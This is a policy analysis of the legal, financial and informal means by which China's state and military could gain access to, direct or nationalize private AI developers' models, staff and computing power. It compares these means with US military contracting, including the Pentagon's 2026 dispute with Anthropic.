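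Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, called the law's obligations to assist "ill-defined and open-ended". The law does not define "support" or limit how long it can last, so an agency could argue that six months of an engineer's time qualifies. In a bulletin for American companies, the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warned that China's security laws may compel the companies' Chinese employees to help with intelligence work. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, goes further and treats Article 7 as an announcement that Beijing would force its citizens and companies to steal secrets. That overstates the text, which requires people to cooperate with intelligence work but does not order everyone to spy.

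The same wording supports a narrower reading. An agency has to act "in accordance with law", the help has to be "necessary", and Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect the rights of individuals and organizations. The law also concerns intelligence work, so it would be hard to apply to building a model for planning air operations. CCAS's *China-National Intelligence Law*, which closely follows Tanner's analysis, notes that between May and June 2017 the drafters softened some of the duties and made the law less explicit about who has them. *China's new intelligence law codifies espionage*, an August 2017 briefing, describes the law as partly an effort to catch up with other countries by consolidating existing practices.

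The narrow reading is more convincing as an account of what the text covers, but the broad reading better reflects how little a company can do if an agency oversteps. Cohen, in *New Regulations on Discipline from CCP's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection*, writes that China's secret police are free to ignore any law when they think it desirable. A developer could not expect much help from the courts either, since China's Administrative Litigation Law excludes lawsuits over acts of state such as national defense. Cohen's point also makes Article 14 less important than both sides assume, because an agency that can ignore the law does not need an article to justify a request.

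Few public records show anyone using Article 14 against a company. This is only weak evidence that agencies rarely use it, because Article 7 requires companies to keep such requests secret. The stated penalty for obstructing intelligence work is modest, at up to 15 days' detention unless the conduct is a crime. A leaked request citing Article 14, along with the company's reply, would show how the agency interpreted "necessary" and whether the company bargained.

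### Data and general assistance

The Data Security Law applies more clearly to model weights. Article 3 defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, which easily covers weights, training logs or a customer's questions. Under Article 35, organizations must cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate a crime. The agency must first go through a "strict" approval process.

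Article 35 of the Data Security Law does not mention the PLA, so a military laboratory that wanted Alibaba's unreleased weights would have to persuade the Ministry of State Security or the police to collect them and pass them on. The ministry could probably find a national security reason for doing so. But the article covers only data that already exist, so it does not oblige Alibaba to train anything new. Under Article 48, a company that refuses can be fined up to 500,000 yuan (about $75,000), which Alibaba could easily afford.

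According to China Justice Observer, the National Security Law imposes a duty to give necessary support and assistance to state security agencies, the police and "relevant military organs". Article 56 of the National Defense Law similarly requires citizens and organizations to assist with military training, combat readiness and other operations. Both duties apply in peacetime, and an official could cite either when asking a developer for help. But neither article sets out a procedure for ordering a particular company to do a particular job, so they are better suited to supporting a request than to enforcing one.

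Article 51 of the National Defense Law gives the state the more specific power to requisition or expropriate equipment, premises and other property for mobilization, with compensation for direct losses. *China's Updated National Defense Law* (Lowsen, 2021) interprets the 2020 revision mainly as strengthening Xi's control over mobilization.

### What a company owes before mobilization

China rewrote its mobilization law in August 2026, its first update since 2010, and the new version took effect on October 1. The legislature's standing committee decides whether to mobilize all or part of the country, and the president then issues the order. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission can act before the committee decides, reporting to it as they do so, according to the official text in 人民日报's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026).

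The Institute for the Study of War's *China Taiwan Update September 4 2026* (2026) warns that Beijing could now use the law short of war, including to mobilize civilian AI companies. Beijing could probably do this before, since the 2010 version already applied to threats against sovereignty, unity, territory or security. Thorne (2024) also told a congressional commission, in *China's National Defense Mobilization System*, that the system covered "war and non-war emergencies".

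The new trigger for mobilization is a threat to China's "development interests". *大陸國防動員法16年來首次大修 增加以黨領軍、習近平強軍思想、平戰轉換條文* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒, interprets this as covering overseas interests, economic growth and technology supply chains. On that interpretation, a foreign ban on chip sales might qualify. But mobilizing the country over chips would be extraordinary, and much more conspicuous than a quiet request to a developer.

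Organizations also have duties before any mobilization:

- Under Article 26, they must answer surveys of "mobilization potential" truthfully and completely. Officials could use such a survey to find out how many chips Moonshot has, which is different from using the chips.
- Under Articles 27 to 29, the designers of important products on an official catalog must take defense requirements into account. If the catalog included AI models or data centers, the PLA could influence their design in peacetime.
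- Under Article 47, organizations with military research or production tasks must keep the necessary technology, data and software ready, build specialist teams and hold drills.

In *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, Hoffman argues that this makes integration into the mobilization system a continuous requirement, and calls Moonshot's Kimi K3 a "mobilizable asset". Hoffman was writing about the earlier draft, but the final law keeps the relevant duties. Hoffman is right that Beijing plans for wartime use years in advance, but the peacetime duties are mostly to provide information and prepare. These articles do not require a developer without a military task to hand over its latest model.

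Article 7, another new provision of the 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law, requires the state to set up a data service system and to collect data closely related to mobilization "in accordance with law". It does not specify what a company must provide or to whom. Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) reads too much into the article when it argues that it removes any meaningful legal barrier between Chinese companies' data and the military.

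Two Chinese scholars gave PLA Daily a broad reading of the new law in October. Article 8 says the state is to develop mobilization forces in "emerging fields," and Xu Kui of the PLA's National Defense University listed AI among them. Li Weihai of the China University of Political Science and Law said mobilization now extends to data support and the scheduling of computing power. This would matter greatly to developers, but Article 8 does not mention computing power. Officials have promised supporting regulations, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026). Those regulations, the product catalog and the survey forms would show how much the state expects from AI developers before a crisis.

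### What changes after mobilization

Article 49 comes closest to compelling research. After mobilization, organizations with military research and production tasks must carry them out, and their suppliers of technology, data and software must give them priority. If Alibaba supplied models to a missile maker, it would have to serve that customer before its civilian ones. Government departments must also arrange for other organizations to lend technology and staff. A ministry could use this to send Moonshot's engineers to a defense institute, though this would support the institute's project rather than redirect Moonshot's own research.

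The April 2026 draft of the revision included penalties for companies that refuse or deliberately delay military purchasing. The government would first order them to comply, then force them to perform and possibly fine them. It is unclear how a civilian developer would come to have a military task. Article 49 refers to purchasing contracts, which suggests the company has agreed to the work, but also to converting and expanding production, which sounds more like an assignment.

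Individual researchers could also be ordered to serve. In the draft, men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 owe "defense service", which includes supporting combat operations. People with special technical skills can serve at any age, and their usual employer keeps paying them. Certain industries, including telecommunications, cybersecurity and defense research, must organize teams for this service in peacetime. AI developers are not on the list, and Datenna describes the same industries in the final version. A cloud company such as Alibaba might count as telecommunications, but Moonshot fits less easily.

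Xu said the new law expands potential conscription to technical specialists who have joined the militia or registered for military service. The draft allowed the government to impose "special work systems" inside companies and restrict where people go. According to Datenna, the final law requires such measures to be necessary, reasonable and timely.

### Requisition and expropriation

Requisition means taking someone's property for temporary use. The April draft kept the basic procedure from 2010:

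1. The government decides to mobilize, and its own stockpiles prove insufficient.
2. A PLA unit submits a request to a civilian government at county level or above.
3. That government takes the property, registers it and gives the owner a receipt.
4. After use, the government returns the property, restoring it first if the military has modified it.
5. It compensates the owner for direct losses and for anything it cannot return.

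The PLA therefore cannot directly take over a data center under this procedure. Exercises and training are a partial exception, for which the cabinet and the Central Military Commission set separate rules.

The draft defines civilian resources as facilities, equipment, premises and "other materials" used for production, services or daily life. Chips and data centers clearly qualify. Model weights fit the definition less clearly, because the Chinese word for "materials" normally refers to physical goods, and returning a file accomplishes little if the government has kept a copy. Seizing the servers could still give the government the weights, unless the developer had encrypted them.

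Between April and August, the drafters added expropriation, which transfers ownership to the state. The chapter's title in the final law includes both expropriation and requisition, although the Institute for the Study of War describes expropriation as replacing requisition. Article 51 of the National Defense Law already allowed expropriation. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* reports that Yang Tai-yuan, chairman of the Taiwanese company Secure Taiwan Associate Corporation, called the new law "a blank check" that could apply to private and foreign companies. The power over property is broad, but if the final version keeps the draft's definition of civilian resources, expropriating a developer's data center would not give the state ownership of the developer.

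*Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, finds that the revision of China's defense mobilization law significantly increases the country's ability to mobilize technological and digital resources quickly, but does not revolutionize the mobilization system.

### Pressure without a legal order

A developer might comply with a request long before anyone cited an article of law. A Party secretary who is also a senior executive can pass on the request in a private conversation. Regulators can delay the registration a company needs to offer a chatbot to the public. A state fund with a small stake can ask questions at a shareholders' meeting or decline to invest in the next round. None of them needs to make an explicit threat, because the company's managers know what they could lose.

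Chinese regulators can punish defiance heavily, as the case of Didi shows. The ride-hailing company, which had once given regulators paper printouts of its data, listed its shares in New York on June 30, 2021, reportedly after regulators had urged it to wait. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration of China announced a cybersecurity review, and two days after that it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi announced in December that it would leave the New York exchange. In July 2022 the regulator fined it 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) for violating data laws, and fined its chairman and president 1 million yuan each. The app did not return to the stores until January 2023.

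Didi's fine was about 16,000 times the maximum for refusing a data request under the Data Security Law. Regulators accused the company of serious violations, including collecting excessive facial recognition data, so the fine may not have been a punishment for its stock market listing. But the timing was a clear warning to other companies.

Didi's dispute was with a civilian regulator. The PLA has no power to remove an app from stores, so it would need the Cyberspace Administration or another agency to do it. Xi leads both the Central Military Commission and the Party's commission on cyberspace, so he could settle the matter if the PLA's request reached him, but a small laboratory's request for a better model probably wouldn't.

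### What an order cannot easily produce

Handing over a finished model is quick. DeepSeek's V3, for example, is about 671 gigabytes at one byte per weight, and copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 90 minutes. The recipient can then test whether the file works, so the developer would have trouble delivering a fake.

Research is much harder to check, because if a project fails, an official cannot easily tell whether the problem was too hard or the researchers withheld their best ideas. The work depends on a developer's staff deciding which experiments to run, noticing when a result looks wrong and thinking of something better. The state can make researchers attend meetings and use travel controls to keep them in China, but it cannot force them to be inventive.

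Technical problems can also limit what state pressure achieves. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing anonymous sources, that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips after it released R1. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train its next model on them but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers in its office, and went back to Nvidia chips for training. If the report is right, DeepSeek was willing to try what the authorities wanted, and the model still came out late.

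China has similar trouble mobilizing its drone industry, the largest in the world. Researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology estimated that the industry could meet only 60 percent of wartime needs. Domino Theory reports that an article from a Beijing defense think tank blamed the shortfall mostly on the difficulty of mobilizing civilian companies, and warned that resources are only potential if the state cannot quickly identify and organize them.

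Forced research can work, however. The Soviet aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev led the development of the Tu-2 bomber while he was a prisoner. A test flight soon shows whether a bomber's design is any good, and benchmarks provide a similar, though less complete, check on AI. The state would also have less need for compulsion in a war over Taiwan, when many researchers might want to help. The problem is greatest in peacetime, when the legal powers are weakest and staff would rather work on other things.

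### An order to adapt an unreleased model

Suppose a PLA intelligence bureau wants a developer's best unreleased model to analyze intercepted messages, and the developer declines. The request could play out like this:

1. The bureau cites Article 14 of the Intelligence Law. The developer could reply that its help is not "necessary" because good open-weight models are available, but it has no promising way to challenge the order in court.
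2. The developer gives in and delivers the weights with the software needed to run them. This takes an afternoon.
3. The bureau has to train the model on real intercepts, which are secret. The developer's engineers cannot see them without clearance, so the bureau's own technicians do the work or wait for some of the engineers to get cleared.
4. The adapted model misreads military slang. The people who built it might find the cause in a day, or might offer a few obvious suggestions and return to their own work.
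5. Four months later, the developer trains a better model. The bureau's copy is now out of date, and it has to make another request.

This is the easiest case for the PLA, because the work is clearly intelligence. If an air force institute wanted the same model to plan strikes, Article 14 would be a poor fit. The institute would have to rely on the vague duty to assist "relevant military organs", or find a regulator willing to pressure the company. After mobilization, a ministry could assign engineers to the institute and a local government could requisition chips for it.

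The bureau reaches the fourth of the five levels of access at step 2, at least for the model itself. That access could be very useful if the model is well ahead of anything public and the bureau has capable technicians. If its technicians are weak, it might get better results from an older open-weight model and an integrator that wants its business.

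## What nationalization would add to the access the PLA already has

If the state owned DeepSeek, it could replace the managers, reassign the researchers and keep new models for itself without negotiating each time. Beijing can already do some of this without ownership. The table compares the benefits of ownership with four substitutes.

| Benefit | Contract | Legal order | State investment | Export rules |
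|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, exclusive use of new models | Yes, if the developer agrees | For finished weights | Not with a small stake | Can only exclude foreigners |
| Secret weights | Yes, at a price | Probably | A veto could block publication | Can block publication, but not theft |
| Denial to foreigners | Only by agreement | Yes | A veto could help | Yes |
| Pooled computing power | Partly, through leases and subsidies | Mainly after mobilization | Can pay for new chips | No |
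| Direction of research | For individual projects | Poorly | Only with control of the company | No |

### Early and exclusive use

The PLA could sign a contract for a copy of each new model as soon as training ends. Exclusive use would cost much more, because the developer would want compensation for the customers it could no longer serve. If the developer refused to sell, the state could probably use a legal order to get the weights, but not much help in adapting them. A small shareholding would not give the state a right to the weights or the help.

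If the state owned an AI company, it would know what the company was working on, including models the PLA had not heard of and so could not request as a customer. But officials can also learn about unreleased models by talking to the developers. Reuters reported in July 2026 that the authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting overseas access to China's best models, including unreleased ones (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The report does not mention any request for copies for the military.

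### Secret weights

To keep a model's weights secret, the state has to prevent both publication and theft. It now has a way to prevent publication. On October 16, 2026, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers that day, before the rules were final.

Officials have not used this power to stop open releases. The proposal would simplify licensing for open-source exports and exempt technology that is already public. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). If officials refused to register a strong model, that would be good evidence that they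 can keep weights secret without owning the developer.

State ownership would do little to prevent theft. A state-owned lab can also have careless staff and badly protected servers, and the government can impose security rules on private labs. Ownership might make the rules easier to enforce, since the state could fire managers who ignored them.

### Denial to foreigners

Export rules are the most direct substitute for ownership here. The October proposal would control who can possess a model more than who can use it, because it would cover a restricted model running on servers abroad but not foreign customers who reach it through a website, app or programming interface.

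Beijing has considered going further. The summer talks covered both closed and open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reported in July, however, that officials had not decided anything and that one of the proposals came from a roundtable of legal scholars, not the government.

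The United States has already tried a stricter approach with the models of Anthropic, a private company, without owning any part of it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models themselves and treated giving someone access to a model as an export. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called both steps novel. By early July the department had revoked an export-control order on Anthropic's main models, according to a Shenzhen government trade bulletin.

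China's government has its own reasons to let foreigners keep using Chinese models. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a Chinese strategy of seeking AI leadership through widespread adoption of open models, though it does not settle whether Beijing prefers this approach or merely adapted to a shortage of chips. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that China's cabinet has called for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". If a state-owned DeepSeek kept its best model secret, programmers around the world could not build on that model.

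### Pooled computing power

China's shortage of AI chips is the best reason to combine the labs' resources. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the country's largest AI data centers. They estimated its power capacity from the rooftop cooling equipment and inferred which chips were inside from Huawei's estimated sales.

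They estimated that Horinger had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, has about 14 times the central estimate.

Pooling would help, but less than one might expect. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, each worth about 0.76 of an H100. Together they equal about 690,000 H100s, or roughly 60 percent of Colossus 2, a single American data center. Huawei had also sold 600,000 of the older 910B. The 910B is a worse chip, but even if it were as good as the 910C, the combined total would only about equal Colossus 2.

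This calculation leaves out China's Nvidia chips, other domestic chips and everything Huawei has sold since March. But a government could not gather all the Huawei chips without shutting down the services that run on them. The chips are also spread across many sites, and training one model across distant data centers is harder than training it in one place.

Buying a developer would not necessarily bring many chips. Huawei owns the chips at Horinger, according to Epoch AI's directory entry *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Zhipu rents much of its computing power. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at its own site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Using the conversion implied by Epoch AI's projections, these would equal about 78,000 H100s, nearly as much computing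 power as Horinger has. But DeepSeek intends to use them to answer users' questions, not to train models, and the schedule depends on how fast Huawei can make them.

The state could concentrate computing power more cheaply than through nationalization by renting Horinger for one lab or telling Huawei which customers to supply first. It could also attach conditions to subsidized computing, which the House committees say some developers already receive. Making Alibaba give up its own chips to help a rival would be harder. A regulator could press Alibaba to do so, but a government that owned both companies would not have to settle payment between them.

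None of these arrangements would produce more chips. Huawei's main limit is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's usable domestic supply in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Money is a smaller obstacle. DeepSeek was valued at about $92 billion in the autumn, enough to pay for 14 data centers like Horinger if Huawei could supply the chips.

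### What state investors can control

Of the benefits of nationalization, control over the direction of research is the hardest to get without ownership. A contract can pay for a particular project, but the developer still decides what its other researchers do. A golden share can include a veto, which can stop a product but can't make a team pursue a different idea.

State investment in the developers has grown quickly. In May 2026, the carrier China Mobile and state-backed funds from Beijing and Shanghai became shareholders in Moonshot, according to Cheng (2026) in China Daily. But MERICS, a German research institute, finds that developers receive less direct state support than companies lower in the supply chain, such as chipmakers.

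Early reports can easily exaggerate the state's role, as happened with DeepSeek. In May, Fortune (2026) described the company's first outside investment as a check from the Chinese government and named the state's main chip fund as lead investor. But the chip fund is not on the list of investors in TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026), and the founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan himself.

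WireScreen found that the national AI fund held 0.28 percent of DeepSeek in August. The fund has a vote but can't overrule Liang, who promised investors that DeepSeek would keep developing open models and put research ahead of short-term revenue, according to Fortune. The state's purchases in the autumn round raised its share to a few percent, which is still far too little for it to change those priorities by itself.

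Moonshot's state shareholders have a larger combined stake but are less united. WireScreen traced the 18.1 percent stake to eighteen government bodies, including the national pension fund with 7.4 percent, Shenzhen's finance bureau with 2.7 percent and the city of Yangzhou with 1 percent. They all invested through funds or partnerships, so fund managers probably cast most of their votes. A pension fund also invests to earn returns for future pensioners, which may conflict with what the PLA wants from Moonshot.

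Beijing could seek more control by buying a bigger stake or asking for special voting rights, but the founders have strong defenses. Liang owns most of DeepSeek's Chinese operating company, and Yang Zhilin holds 51.8 percent of Moonshot's. Yan Junjie has less than a quarter of MiniMax's shares but keeps control because his shares carry extra votes. To direct research against these founders' wishes, the state would need to take control from them or put them under heavy pressure.

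A change to a company's articles of association that gave a state investor the power to approve research plans would be useful evidence of state control. So would the appointment of a research chief whom the founder had opposed. A larger state shareholding would be much weaker evidence.

### What a takeover would cost

The damage to incentives would depend on how the state took over. China Mobile has private shareholders even though the state controls it, so a state-owned lab could still reward employees with shares. A seizure without fair payment would do much more damage, including at other companies. Moonshot, StepFun and DeepSeek were reportedly preparing stock listings in August, according to WireScreen. Their founders and investors would have less reason to build a valuable lab if they expected to lose it.

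The state would also have to replace private money. Investors other than the state supplied about 77 billion yuan ($11.5 billion) of DeepSeek's autumn round. Some might stay if the government promised a good return, but they would have to trust a government that had just removed the founder.

Travel controls make it harder for researchers to leave China, but a DeepSeek engineer could still move to ByteDance or start a company in Hangzhou. Such moves have shaped the industry. WireScreen analyzed a 2025 list of 52 leading figures in Chinese AI and found that 16 had worked at Microsoft, most of them at its Beijing research lab. Several of the 16 went on to run their own companies. To keep researchers at a nationalized lab, Beijing might have to restrict job changes inside the country or take over several labs at once.

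State ownership would also make American restrictions more likely. A developer owned by China's state asset agency would meet the Pentagon's definition of a Chinese military company if it operated in the United States. Staying private offers only partial protection. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI labs on its Entity List in 2025, according to a source quoted in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Zhipu is already on that list and has less to lose than MiniMax, which has a foreign holding company.

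State-owned defense firms have struggled with AI, which is why the PLA turned to commercial suppliers, but they also build advanced weapons such as the J-35 fighter. A fighter program can work toward similar requirements for years with one main customer, while an AI lab may have to abandon its plans within weeks because a rival has found a better method. A state company that needs approval for each change would probably adapt more slowly.

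Government planning did not produce China's leading AI labs by itself, either. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts that after ChatGPT appeared, Chinese commentators asked why a national AI plan launched five years earlier had not led to comparable breakthroughs. None of the five companies that WireScreen studied began as a state-owned firm. This is some evidence that private labs do better, but the state has not yet tried to take over a successful one, so nobody knows how much of a lab's ability would survive a takeover.

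### How the American military gets frontier AI

The US military buys frontier AI by contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. The government did not need to own the companies, but it had to agree on terms with them.

The Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over those terms in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to prioritize government orders.

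On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The Pentagon then applied the supply-chain label, and Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

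The dispute shows why a government with several good suppliers has little need to own one. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic and buy from OpenAI instead. But punishing Anthropic did not get the Pentagon access to Claude on the terms it wanted, and losing Anthropic would have been much more serious if no other company had a good enough model.

The PLA has several developers to choose from. A Chinese company would find it hard to refuse the PLA publicly, so it might sign a contract and then assign its weakest engineers to the work. If the state owned the company, it could replace managers who did this, but the new managers would have to be able to recognize poor research.

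### A stronger model that nobody can download

Suppose a private Chinese developer trains a model far better than any open-weight one. It stops publishing weights and sells access only over the internet. A PLA command wants to use the model on a closed network. The five levels of access would work out as follows:

1. **Using published weights.** The command can keep running the developer's older models, or switch to another company's, but it cannot download the new one. This channel fails immediately.
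2. **Buying through an integrator.** The integrator has no weights to install either. It could connect the command to the developer's online service, but the service would not work on a closed network, and the developer would see the military's questions. This channel fails too, unless the developer licenses a copy to the integrator.
3. **Contracting with the developer.** The developer could install the model on the command's servers and replace it whenever a better version was ready. This would solve the problem if the developer agreed.
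4. **Reaching unreleased models and staff.** The contract could include early versions and a few engineers with security clearance. If the company refused, an order could get the files but not the engineers' willing help.
5. **Directing the developer's work.** The command might want half the company's chips for six months to train a model for air operations. The developer would fall behind its competitors if it accepted, so an ordinary contract probably would not be enough.

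The cheapest way to solve the command's immediate problem is therefore a level 3 license with regular updates. A state-owned carrier could sign it on the PLA's behalf, as China Telecom has installed DeepSeek for a city government. This would make the military customer less obvious, but the developer could still face sanctions if the arrangement became known.

A license fee could be high enough to interest the developer and still be far below the cost of buying the company. A fee of 1 billion yuan a year, for example, would be more than 800 times the average military AI contract with a private firm and over three times Zhipu's 2024 revenue. It would also be less than 0.2 percent of DeepSeek's autumn valuation.

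The command would also need enough hardware to run the model, and owning the developer would not reduce that requirement. A model with 2 trillion weights, at one byte each, would fit on four servers with eight H100s apiece, but not on the 16 H100s that a PLA laboratory requested in 2025.

If the developer turned down the money, officials could withhold its supply of Huawei chips or permission to release its next product until it signed. That would be unpleasant for the company but leave its managers and owners in place.

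Ownership becomes more useful at Level 5. Even there, the state could first offer the developer extra chips for the air operations model, so that the developer would not have to give up its own work. This would be cheaper than a takeover as long as Huawei had chips to spare. If Huawei had none, some of the developer's projects would have to stop, and a founder with most of the votes could refuse to stop any.
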